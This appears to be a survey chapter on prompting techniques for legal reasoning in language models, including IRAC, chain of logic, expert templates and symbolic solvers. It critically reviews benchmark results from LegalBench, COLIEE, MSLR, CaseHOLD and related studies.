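Jiang and Yang's legal syllogism prompt only tells the model what the three parts of a legal syllogism are, starting with the law. They tested GPT-3 models without solved examples on Chinese criminal cases from the CAIL2018 collection, and this prompt beat both their baseline and chain-of-thought prompting.

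The prompt here doesn't contain the relevant law, so the model has to supply it from training, which may be why the template helped. In the robbery case from the first section, GPT-3 listed a kick and a taking and called them assault and theft. If a model first has to write down the law on robbery, the words "force" and "taking" will already be next to each other in its text when it analyzes the facts. On this explanation, the template adds no legal knowledge but gets the model to use the law it learned in training. The benefit should then be smaller in COLIEE, where the prompt already includes the articles.

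To separate some of these ingredients, Steging and colleagues worked with legal experts on five elements that a prompt could include: extra legal guidelines, one solved example, dictionary definitions, formal representations of the articles, and an IRAC-style structure. On a legal entailment task, adding more elements raised the average accuracy of the smaller models. For any given model and sub-task, however, a subset of the elements usually worked best. A subset also worked best on average for the most advanced reasoning model they tested. Five elements allow 32 combinations, so the best one for a given model needs checking on new questions before anyone relies on it.

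### Marking the analysis

A true-or-false score cannot show whether a model followed a lawyer's method. In *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023), Kang, Qu and colleagues had law students write full IRAC analyses of 50 scenarios and mark ChatGPT's answers to 40 of them. Half of those 40 scenarios concerned Malaysian contract law, and the rest concerned whether a child counts as a dependent under an Australian statute.

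The students found 37 of the 40 answers fluent. They judged the reasoning correct and consistent in only 2, and the references to statutes and precedents correct and complete in only 1. In one scenario, Anna owes Bob 10,000 ringgit. Her father offers Bob 2,500 if he gives up the rest, and Bob agrees but later changes his mind. ChatGPT wrote that the agreement might not bind Bob if Anna gave no consideration, meaning something of value in exchange for his promise. The marker noted that ChatGPT had found the right concept but had not applied it to the facts.

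The prompt in this example contained only the scenario and the question, and did not mention IRAC. It therefore shows how far ChatGPT's ordinary answers were from a lawyer's analysis, but not whether an IRAC instruction would have helped. Kang and colleagues tested three other kinds of help:

- When they added a similar scenario with its IRAC analysis, the number of answers with good reasoning rose from 2 to 15. Ten of the 15 were about the Australian statute, where every scenario asks the same question.
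- When they split the question into smaller ones, such as whether a promise had consideration, the number rose only to 4, although ChatGPT identified the legal concepts more often.
- When they gave ChatGPT the students' own reasoning without the final answer, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 to 0.89.

The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because once somebody has matched every fact to the right rule, little is left to do except state the conclusion. The starting point of 0.10 also looks too low, since ChatGPT scored 0.67 and 0.44 on the two areas of law when the researchers asked for a one-word answer.

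The smaller questions were a kind of template, but someone who knew the relevant law had written them for each scenario. IRAC as a four-word instruction doesn't divide a rule into its parts. Chain of logic, a prompt covered in the next section, makes the model do that itself.

### Separating knowledge from structure

*LEGO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on what a template adds. The LEGO system retrieves articles of the Chinese Civil Code, then has a small model, Qwen3-8B, write its analysis in a format that legal experts designed.

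The retrieval relies on a map of the code that experts built over seven months. Its 409 cards each state a rule with its conditions, effects and exceptions, and they link to the articles of the code. Ordinary retrieval looks for articles with similar wording, which can mislead. In one exam question, repeated references to transport point to the article on a carrier's liability, but the person concerned has no contract with the transport company.

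Chen and colleagues tested several prompts on 723 questions from China's national judicial exam. Some questions have more than one right option, and an answer counted only if it selected exactly the right set. These are the percentages correct:

| Prompt | No articles | Articles LEGO retrieved | Correct articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25.5 | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| General step-by-step | 29.2 | 35.6 | 34.7 |
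| IRAC | 31.1 | 37.3 | 37.9 |
| LEGO's expert prompt | – | 40.5 | 41.2 |

Supplying the correct articles raised accuracy by about 6 points with each of the first three prompts. When the articles were supplied (last column), accuracy was 10 points higher with the expert prompt than with direct answering, so the model benefits from both the articles and the prompt. But even with the correct articles and the best prompt, it got nearly three in five questions wrong, so much of the difficulty lies in applying the articles.

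It is less certain that IRAC works better than a general instruction. IRAC scored 3.2 points higher with the correct articles and 1.8 points higher with LEGO's retrieval, but 2.1 and 0.3 points lower with two other retrieval methods. Differences this small could be due to chance, even with 723 questions.

The expert prompt did better than the general instruction under every retrieval method. It tells the model to write down the provisions and how they relate, then the facts without legal conclusions, and then a judgment on each option. Chen and colleagues added eleven instructions to this structure, which experts refined by studying the model's errors. Some provide legal knowledge, such as a warning not to confuse the validity of a contract with the transfer of property. Others cover exam technique, such as checking whether the question asks for the correct or the incorrect statements. The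 comparison can't show whether the structure, the legal knowledge or the exam technique produced the gain.

An experiment to isolate the effect of structure would change only the steps and keep the articles, the solved examples and the position of the answer the same. One prompt could name IRAC's steps and another could list the same number of general steps, such as "read, compare, check, answer". If both scored the same, the legal names would add nothing beyond a reminder to work in stages. None of these studies makes that comparison.

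### A prescribed chain against the model's own

MSLR, a benchmark of Chinese insider-trading cases, tests something close to it. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, collected 1,389 official decisions and recorded the steps of each in about 43 fields, such as dates, amounts and the rules applied. They then gave models the facts and asked for a full legal analysis under three prompts:

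1. The standard prompt asks for a complete chain of reasoning but doesn't prescribe the steps.
2. The human-designed prompt prescribes six: how the inside information formed, who knew it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty.
3. The self-initiated prompt tells the model to plan its own path from the facts and then follow it.

Even the standard prompt asks for reasoning, so the experiment tests whether people or the model should choose the steps, not whether writing them out helps. The researchers measured what share of the recorded fields each analysis matched, and had DeepSeek-R1 grade how complete and well reasoned it was. The table shows how the human-designed steps affected six of the 19 models.

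| Model | Type | Fields matched, standard | Fields matched, human-designed | Grade, standard | Grade, human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | ordinary | 53.5 | 58.9 | 58.1 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 65.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |
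| o3-mini | reasoning | 63.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |

The prescribed steps helped most of the ordinary models and all four models with extra legal training, but they lowered the grades of five of the seven reasoning models. Legal experts who read the outputs found that the reasoning models misapplied provisions and made up parts of the analysis when they had to follow the human-designed steps. Yu, Lin and colleagues think the prompt interfered with the way these models had learned to reason. On the LSAT, detailed instructions made almost no difference to reasoning models, so these particular steps, rather than instructions in general, may have caused the harm.

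Chains that the models planned themselves did better than the human-designed ones and still covered the main legal elements. This suggests that capable models can already work out a rough structure for such an analysis, at least in an area of law where the elements are always the same.

Both measures have weaknesses. An analysis can match fewer fields simply because it mentions fewer details. DeepSeek-R1 also graded its own work and gave itself the highest grade under the standard prompt, although its grades agreed with legal experts' grades on 88% of a sample of 380 outputs.

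### COLIEE in 2026

COLIEE scores have risen a great deal since 2022. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes the system that won the 2026 entailment task, which judged 79 of 82 statements correctly (96.3%). It combined the votes of nine setups of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. The rules allowed only open models released before 15 July 2025, so this score is not the best that current models can do.

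A legal template failed badly in the same competition. In *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model. One contained similar solved statements, six true and six false, and asked for a direct answer. The other had no examples and instructed the model to resolve cross-references, break the articles into requirements and effects, identify the facts, match them to the requirements and then conclude. A third system sent easy statements to the first prompt and hard ones to the second. The table shows the percentage of statements each system judged correctly on the 2026 test and three older ones.

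| Test | Solved examples, direct answer | Legal steps, no examples | Choice by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| 2019 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 82.7 |
| 2020 | 88.9 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| 2026 | 87.8 | 50.0 | 80.5 |

On the older tests, the two prompts scored similarly and combining them worked best. In 2026, the prompt with legal steps scored no better than guessing. Ngo and colleagues blame its strict instructions, which told the model to reject a statement if it found any mismatch or logical leap. A system that rejected every statement would score about 50%. A fault in how the software read the answers could produce the same score, and counting the "correct" and "incorrect" answers would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the result is a poor measure of the model's legal reasoning, and the good scores on older tests did not predict the failure.

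In a related COLIEE task, the system must also find the relevant articles. Alshehri and colleagues got 65 of 82 statements right in the competition, and 75 afterwards with an IRAC prompt and a larger model, Qwen3-235B. They attribute the gain to the model, but the prompt changed at the same time. Ngo and colleagues got 78 right with the same model and a prompt built on solved examples instead of IRAC, though they also used a different method to find the articles.

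## Federal court jurisdiction: rules with several elements

An IRAC prompt tells a model to apply the rule, but not how to divide it into elements or combine the findings on each one. Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, introduced a prompt that covers both steps. They tested it mainly on a rule about which lawsuits US federal courts can hear, using cases from the LegalBench benchmark.

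### LegalBench

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks, many of them written by legal professionals, and sorted them into six types:

- *Issue-spotting*: the model decides, for example, whether a post on a legal advice forum raises a question about welfare benefits.
- *Rule recall*: the model states a rule from memory or says where to find it.
- *Rule conclusion*: the model gets a rule and some facts and gives the outcome.
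- *Rule application*: the model gets the same cases but must also explain its answer.
- *Interpretation*: the model answers questions about a legal text, usually a contract clause.
- *Rhetorical understanding*: the model identifies, for example, whether a sentence in a court opinion defines a term.

A person with legal training checked whether the explanations for rule application were free of errors and whether they contained any analysis. In one task, the question is whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, covers the sale of a bicycle. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts and gives the right outcome contains no error, but it has no analysis unless it includes the step that a bicycle is a good.

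| Model | Issue-spotting | Rule recall | Rule conclusion | Application, free of errors | Application, contains analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 46.3 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |
| Claude 1 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |

In a 2022 pilot, Guha and colleagues reported that models generally did best at classification, such as recognizing types of contract clause, and worst at application. In the full benchmark, GPT-4 and Claude 1 were weakest at rule recall. This comparison is rough because the categories use different tasks and measures, and the application prompts help the models by supplying the rule. Comparing conclusion with application is more informative because both use the same tasks. All three models gave the right outcome more often than they explained it without an error.

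### Diversity jurisdiction

A federal court can hear a lawsuit under state law if no plaintiff comes from the same state as any defendant and the amount in dispute is more than $75,000. Lawyers call this diversity jurisdiction. LegalBench uses simplified rules for adding claims together:

- A plaintiff may add up separate claims against the same defendant.
- A plaintiff may not add claims against one defendant to claims against another.
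- Two plaintiffs may not add their claims together.

Guha and colleagues call the task extremely simple and say first-year law students should get every case right. A program generated the cases at six levels, from one plaintiff with one claim against one defendant to two plaintiffs who each have two claims against each of two defendants.

In one case, Noah, from Idaho, and Elijah, from Connecticut, are suing Theodore, who comes from Wyoming. Each of them claims $57,000 for medical malpractice and $16,000 for legal malpractice. The rule becomes three statements:

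- A: Noah and Theodore are from different states.
- B: Elijah and Theodore are from different states.
- C: Each plaintiff's claims against Theodore add up to more than $75,000.

The court has jurisdiction if (A and B and C) is true. A and B are true, but the claims total $57,000 + $16,000 = $73,000, so C is false. The expression becomes (true and true and false), which is false, so the court cannot hear the case. If the legal malpractice claims were for $20,000 each, the total would be $77,000 and the answer would change.

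The difficulty is knowing which claims to add. Someone who combines the two plaintiffs' claims gets $146,000 and wrongly concludes that the court has jurisdiction, even though the arithmetic is correct. Someone who compares each claim separately with $75,000 gets this case right by luck but would get the $77,000 version wrong.

### The six steps

A chain-of-logic prompt contains one solved example about a different rule, followed by the new rule, facts and question. The model therefore has to work out the elements of the new rule itself.

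Servantez and colleagues illustrate the method with personal jurisdiction, which concerns whether the courts of a particular state can hear a claim against a defendant. Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a repair in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who sues him there. GPT-3.5 handled the case like this:

1. *Label the input.* The prompt marks the rule, the facts and the issue.
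2. *Split the rule into elements.* A: the defendant is domiciled in the state. B: the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state. C: the claim arises out of those contacts.
3. *Write the logical expression.* Jurisdiction exists if (A or (B and C)).
4. *Answer a question about each element.* A is false because Dustin lives in Arizona. B is true because he repairs computers in Oregon. C is true because the crash happened in Oregon.
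5. *Put the answers into the expression.* This gives (false or (true and true)).
6. *Resolve the expression.* The result is true, so the court has jurisdiction.

The researchers compared chain of logic with several other prompts. One had no example, and another had an example with only the answer. A chain-of-thought prompt had an example with an explanation by a legal professional. A self-ask prompt had an example with a series of follow-up questions and answers before the conclusion. As with chain of logic, each example concerned a different rule from the test case.

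The third rule in the table, the J.Crew blocker, is a loan agreement clause that restricts the borrower from transferring intellectual property to its subsidiaries. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Rule | No example | Example, answer only | Chain of thought | Self-ask | Chain of logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Personal jurisdiction | 68.0 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 60.0 | 78.0 |
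| GPT-3.5 | Diversity jurisdiction | 73.9 | 73.5 | 69.7 | 70.7 | 88.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | J.Crew blocker | 87.0 | 72.2 | 66.7 | 74.0 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | Personal jurisdiction | 84.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4 | Diversity jurisdiction | 87.1 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 78.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4 | J.Crew blocker | 100 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 92.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Personal jurisdiction | 66.0 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
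| Llama 2 70B | Diversity jurisdiction | 65.9 | 57.7 | 60.7 | 52.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | J.Crew blocker | 90.7 | 81.5 | 92.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Personal jurisdiction | 56.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Diversity jurisdiction | 65.4 | 46.3 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 72.4 |
| Mistral 7B | J.Crew blocker | 61.1 | 46.3 | 37.0 | 16.7 | 63.0 |

Chain of logic has the highest score in nine of the twelve rows. The diversity results are the most reliable because they cover 1,800 cases. The other two rules have only 50 and 54 cases, so chain of logic's 4-point lead over chain of thought on personal jurisdiction with GPT-3.5 amounts to two cases.

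Most of GPT-3.5's gain on diversity jurisdiction came from cases that required adding amounts together. On cases like Noah and Elijah's, chain of logic scored 36 points higher than the best alternative, and the other prompts did little better than guessing. At the hardest level, chain of logic was still the best method, but got only 61.7% of cases right. GPT-4 had much less room to improve, since it already got 93.6% of the diversity cases right with an answer-only example. With chain of logic, it got 94.3% right.

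The rule in these prompts required an amount over $75,000 but did not specify which claims a plaintiff may add together to reach that amount. Splitting the rule into elements could not supply that information, so it had to come from the models' training.

GPT-4's result on the J.Crew blocker may show a risk of translating rules literally. The rule in the prompt joins its two conditions with "and", while Servantez and colleagues describe the same task elsewhere with "or". If the answer key requires only one condition for a "yes", a model that writes (A and B) will wrongly reject clauses that meet only one. That could explain GPT-4's four errors, although GPT-3.5 did well on the same task.

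### Errors that chain of logic removes

The other prompts led to three kinds of error that the extra steps are meant to prevent:

- *A condition that isn't in the rule.* With chain of thought, GPT-4 denied jurisdiction because Dustin planned to move to New York, although future residence is not an element.
- *A missing element.* With self-ask, it asked about only two of the three elements and left out whether the defendant had sufficient contacts with the state.
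- *A wrong combination.* It correctly found that the defendant was domiciled in the state, which is enough on its own, but still concluded that the court had no jurisdiction.

Listing the elements first guards against the first two errors, and writing out the "or" guards against the third.

Servantez and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with one step removed at a time. Accuracy fell by 49.3 points without the questions about each element, 25.9 without the labelled input, 14.8 without the logical expression and 12.9 without the list of elements. Removing either of the method's last two steps lowered accuracy by 5.5 points or less. The researchers report these results for personal jurisdiction, but that set has 50 cases, so accuracy can only change in steps of 2 points. Most of the figures fit a set of 54 cases, the size of the J.Crew set, so it is uncertain which rule the results are for.

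Chain of thought produced weak results in this experiment, but in the 2022 pilot it raised GPT-3's F1 score from 0.74 to 0.78 on diversity jurisdiction and from 0.58 to 0.79 on personal jurisdiction. The examples may explain the difference. Earlier work on LegalBench generally showed the model the same rule applied to other facts, so it could copy much of the reasoning. It can copy less from an explanation of a different rule.

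### How errors accumulate

A model that makes a separate finding on each element has several chances to go wrong. Suppose a rule has five elements and the model judges each one correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five findings are right is

> 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

To get all five right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99% accurate on each element.

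In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that confuses the plaintiff with the defendant may get several elements wrong at once. The five findings would all be right in 95% of cases if the errors all fell in the same cases, and in 75% if no two errors ever fell in the same case. The estimate of 77% is therefore close to the lowest possible result for this level of accuracy.

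It also overstates the risk of a wrong *conclusion*. When a rule joins its elements with "and", it is not satisfied if any element fails. If exactly one of the five fails, the model reaches the wrong conclusion only when it misjudges that element and gets the other four right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4%.

| Facts of the case | All five findings right | Conclusion right |
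|---|---|---|
| All five elements met | 77% | 77% |
| One element not met | 77% | 96% |
| Two elements not met | 77% | 99.8% |

Under these assumptions, the model mostly errs by rejecting claims that should succeed. If the rule joined its elements with "or", it would mostly err by accepting claims that should fail.

In the second row, the model reaches the right conclusion through a faulty analysis in about 19% of cases. GPT-3.5 did this on LegalBench when Sophia, from Nebraska, sued Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. It wrote that the parties were not diverse because they came from different states, which is backwards. It still correctly concluded that there was no jurisdiction, because $34,000 is too little.

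### Hearsay and a symbolic solver

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, separated the elements more strictly and used a symbolic solver to combine them at the end, as some of the tax experiments did with Prolog. They used LegalBench's hearsay task. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party introduces to prove that the statement is true. The task ignores the many exceptions that allow hearsay as evidence.

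In one case, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked if he did it. The method has three stages:

1. The model identifies the issue, the statement (the smile and nod) and what it asserts (that Martin punched James).
2. The model decides whether each of five conditions holds, such as whether Martin made the statement outside court and whether it serves to prove the truth of what it asserts.
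3. The solver checks whether the findings satisfy the definition of hearsay.

In one version, the model also had to judge opposite conditions, such as "in court" as well as "out of court". This was meant to stop it from looking only for evidence that a condition holds. In another version, the model got the same definitions but reached the conclusion itself, in a single response. Converted from percentages, these are the numbers of correct answers on 94 cases:

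| Model | Examples only | Chain of thought | Elements, solver | Elements and opposites, solver | Elements, no solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74 | 77 | 73 | 88 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 69 | 74 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69 | 67 | 61 | 70 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75 | 79 | 62 | 59 | 68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 72 | 50 | 69 | 69 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72 | 73 | 65 | 67 | 71 |

Compared with examples alone, the full method helped o1 a great deal, o3-mini slightly, and GPT-4o mini by a single case. The other three models did worse with the full method than with chain of thought. Sadowski and Chudziak report that o3-mini's F1 score rose from 0.740 with examples alone to 0.867 with the full method, but their precision and recall figures imply a score of about 0.80, so the gain was roughly half as large as they state.

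Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified all 41 examples of hearsay but also labelled 35 of the 53 other items as hearsay. The calculation above, which assumed that a model is equally likely to err in either direction, showed the opposite pattern. A model that tends to label every condition as met will accept too many cases, even under a rule that requires all five conditions.

Some elements are also much harder than others. Suppose a party wants to prove that Arthur knew English, and the evidence is that he told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary robbed the bank. This is not hearsay, because it makes no difference whether Mary robbed the bank. In Guha and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 got 97% of standard hearsay cases right but only 45% of the 20 cases in which the statement was not offered to prove that what it said was true. An average accuracy per element would not show that weakness.

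### Results for newer models

In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) repeated the hearsay test with a different solver and eleven newer models, including GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The average F1 score (out of 100) was 73.2 with examples only, 76.4 with chain of thought and 75.9 with elements and a solver, so separating the elements gave no average advantage over chain of thought. Adding opposite conditions, which had helped o1 so much, lowered the average to 73.2.

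Behind the averages, results differed widely between models. All four OpenAI models scored higher with elements and a solver than with chain of thought, with GPT-5.2 rising from 77.2 to 84.8. Six of the other seven models scored lower, with Kimi K2 falling from 86.4 to 74.1. The highest score was 86.4 for both methods, which GPT-5 Mini reached with elements and a solver and Kimi K2 reached with chain of thought.

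The method did better outside law. Its average score across hearsay, a task about scientific abstracts and a task about eligibility for clinical trials was 79.8, compared with 74.1 for chain of thought. Using the solver instead of letting the model combine its own findings added about 20 points on clinical trials but less than one on hearsay. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that the solver cannot compensate when the hard part is making the findings.

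Scores on LegalBench as a whole have risen more slowly than the progress of models on mathematics might suggest. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), dated 13 October, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6%, compared with 82.2% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 64.4% for GPT-3.5. Several models appear with their thinking mode both on and off:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
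|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 82.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September 2025) | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.0 | 76.1 |

Trained reasoning helped DeepSeek V3.2 considerably but made little difference to most of the other models. These totals are a poor guide to rules with several elements, because nearly three quarters of LegalBench's tasks involve interpretation, often of a single contract clause. They also don't measure the effect of chain of logic. GPT-4 scored 94.3% on diversity jurisdiction in 2024, so the prompt had little room to help stronger models with that rule, and the hearsay results give no reason to expect a general benefit on other rules.

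Some later systems that make several calls to a model also handle the elements of a rule separately. According to *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgment, some assign a separate AI agent to each element.

### When the meaning of an element is in dispute

Dustin's case shows a limit that neither a longer chain nor a solver removes. With chain of thought, GPT-3.5 answered that there was no jurisdiction because the crash was unrelated to Dustin's repair business, even though he had contacts with Oregon. With chain of logic, it answered that the claim did arise out of those contacts because the crash happened in Oregon. Both answers combine their findings correctly and differ only on element C.

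Servantez and colleagues treat the second answer as correct, but its reasoning is thin. It does not mention that Dustin was driving to a repair, the fact that best connects the crash with his business. However, the repair was in Washington, and he was only passing through Oregon. A lawyer would ask how closely a claim must relate to a defendant's business in the state, which the expression (A or (B and C)) does not specify.

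LegalBench includes only tasks with objectively correct answers, so it largely avoids elements that lawyers could reasonably read in two ways. Servantez and colleagues also note that its rules are simpler than many real ones. High scores therefore show little about how a model handles such elements.

Writing out the expression can still show whether the dispute matters. With A false and B true, Dustin's case depends entirely on C, so a lawyer should look for precedents on C. If he lived in Oregon, A would be true and the court would have jurisdiction however C was interpreted.

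## Precedents: choosing holdings and distinguishing cases

The conditions in the tax code and the jurisdiction rules were written out. In common-law countries such as the United States, lawyers often have to argue from earlier decisions instead. Later courts follow a decision's *holding*, which is the court's ruling on a point of law given the facts of the case. A lawyer whose client would lose under an earlier holding tries to *distinguish* the earlier case, which means pointing to a difference between the two cases that justifies another result.

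*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about trade secrets. Company B sued a former employee for taking its secrets and lost because it had no security measures. Company A is now suing a former employee too. It also had no security measures, and it had waived its employees' confidentiality agreement. But its former employee knew the information was confidential.

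If Company B's case had established that a company without security measures always loses, Company A would lose by deduction. Company A's lawyer can reply that nothing in the earlier case favoured Company B, so the court never had to decide whether an employee's knowledge can make up for missing security. The employee's lawyer can answer that the waiver makes Company A's claim even weaker than Company B's. The judge has to weigh the knowledge against the missing security and the waiver, and the earlier decision does not settle how much each should count. Noah and Elijah's case in the previous section required no weighing, because $73,000 is not more than $75,000.

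### Factors and significant distinctions

Researchers in law and computing use the term *factor* for a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. CATO, a 1990s program for teaching students to argue from cases, uses 26 factors for trade secret law, and they can be easy to mix up. In an example from *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), one factor applies if somebody could learn the information by reverse-engineering the product, and another only if the defendant actually did so.

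*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes how an argument in CATO proceeds. One side cites a precedent, and the opponent distinguishes it or cites a case that went the other way. The first side can then *downplay* a difference by pointing to another factor that can serve as a substitute. CATO identifies substitutes using a hierarchy in which factors support broader concerns (such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential) and concerns support legal issues. One factor can substitute for another only if both support the same concern or issue.

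Zhang, Gray and colleagues turned this scheme into three tasks for language models:

1. *Identify the distinctions.* A factor is a distinction if it favours the precedent's winner and appears only in the precedent, or favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the new case. The employee's knowledge is a distinction in Company A's case. The waiver isn't, because it gives the court one more reason to follow the precedent.
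2. *Judge one distinction.* A lawyer can emphasise it if the other case has no effective support for the same side on some concern or issue, and can downplay it if the other case has a substitute. Company A can emphasise its employee's knowledge because nothing had put Company B's employee on notice. If something else had, the employee's lawyer could downplay the difference.
3. *Find all the significant distinctions.* These are the ones that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent cannot downplay.

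Links in the hierarchy are strong or weak. A factor with only a weak link to a concern doesn't count if another factor in the same case favors the other side and has a strong link to that concern.

For each task, a program generated 253 pairs of cases with four factors each and calculated the right answers. The models received the factors as short codes, along with the definitions, a procedure to follow and a solved example. For the second and third tasks, they also received the hierarchy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

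| Model | Identify distinctions | Judge one distinction | Find all significant ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3 235B, non-thinking | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 |

An answer to the last task counted only if the whole set was right, so some decline is inevitable. If Qwen3's thinking version judged each distinction correctly 78.7% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right in 38% of cases, close to the 34% it scored. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 72% with four distinctions. Two cases with four factors each can contain at most eight distinctions, and even with eight the calculation gives 52%, more than twice GPT-5's actual score.

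So something other than accumulated errors must have lowered GPT-5's score. The generator built separate cases for each task, and those for the last task may have been harder. GPT-5 may also have repeatedly misread the same definition. The definition of downplaying is easy to misapply. Even the worked example in the paper's appendix searches the wrong case for the substitute, though this doesn't change its answer.

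In one published chain of thought, gpt-oss-120b was asked whether it was a significant distinction that the defendant's product was identical to the plaintiff's. The model wrote that nothing in the precedent supported the plaintiff on the same issues. It missed that the precedent's defendant had used invasive techniques to get the information, which supported the plaintiff on one of those issues through a different concern in the hierarchy.

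A program can solve all three tasks because the hardest legal work is already done. The facts are given as factors, and the strong and weak links specify how much each factor counts. The low scores therefore show that the models had trouble following a long procedure, but the tasks did not test how well a model would judge whether an employee's knowledge should outweigh a lack of security measures.

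### Does thinking longer help?

The two versions of Qwen3 provide the best evidence that reasoning before answering helps models distinguish cases. The thinking version scored 49 points higher than the non-thinking version when judging one distinction and 34 points higher when finding all the significant ones. However, the two are separate releases, so their training may differ in other ways too. It is also unclear how the non-thinking version's 30% compares with random guessing. The paper describes the answer as two yes-or-no judgments, which would put guessing at about 25%, but the published prompt requires only one, which would put it at 50%.

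Zhang, Gray and colleagues nevertheless emphasise that models "consistently" spent more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones. These are the average numbers of thinking tokens:

| Model | One distinction, right | One distinction, wrong | All significant, right | All significant, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,081 | 4,456 | 6,126 | 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,977 | 2,951 | 7,371 | 6,896 |
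| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 9,246 | 10,872 | 15,393 | 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,568 | 1,865 | 3,607 | 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,088 | 5,250 | 15,263 | 15,290 |

The pattern is clear for GPT-5, Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b, but Gemini 2.5 Flash shows almost no difference on the last task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used slightly more tokens on its right answers in both.

Even where models make more mistakes when they think longer, this doesn't show that long thinking causes the mistakes. Hard cases probably take longer and also produce more errors. An experimenter would have to give the same model the same cases with different limits on its thinking to test whether the length itself matters.

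Comparisons between models show that the length of a chain of thought alone is a poor guide to accuracy. When judging one distinction, Qwen3 used three times as many tokens as GPT-5 and was right less often. On the last task, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both used more than 15,000 tokens, but Qwen3 got three times as many cases right. Qwen3's chains were repetitive and restated the definitions several times, yet Zhang, Gray and colleagues found its checking more methodical than gpt-oss-120b's.

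### Choosing a holding

CaseHOLD, a 2021 benchmark, tests a simpler skill. American judges often cite a case and summarise its holding in brackets. CaseHOLD removes the summary, and the model has to choose it from five options. The four wrong options are similarly worded holdings from other citations.

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, gives an example question about the Coast Guard's power to search ships. All five options concern the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, but only one mentions the high seas. All eight models Arvin tested chose it. To answer such a question, a model has to recognise which ruling fits the passage, but it doesn't have to compare the facts of two cases or weigh anything.

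*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting on CaseHOLD and ContractNLI. In ContractNLI, a model reads text from a contract and a statement, such as a claim that somebody may copy confidential information. The model must decide whether the contract entails the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

Vaddi tested seven small open models and two inexpensive commercial ones, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For chain-of-thought, Vaddi prompted the models to identify the key legal concepts, relate them to the question, consider the relevant principles and then answer. The table gives average accuracy over three samples of 500 questions. Guessing would score 20% on CaseHOLD and about 33% on ContractNLI.

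| Model | CaseHOLD, direct | CaseHOLD, with steps | ContractNLI, direct | ContractNLI, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-A3B | 69.2 | 37.3 | 75.9 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.1 | 49.9 | 76.1 | 77.1 |
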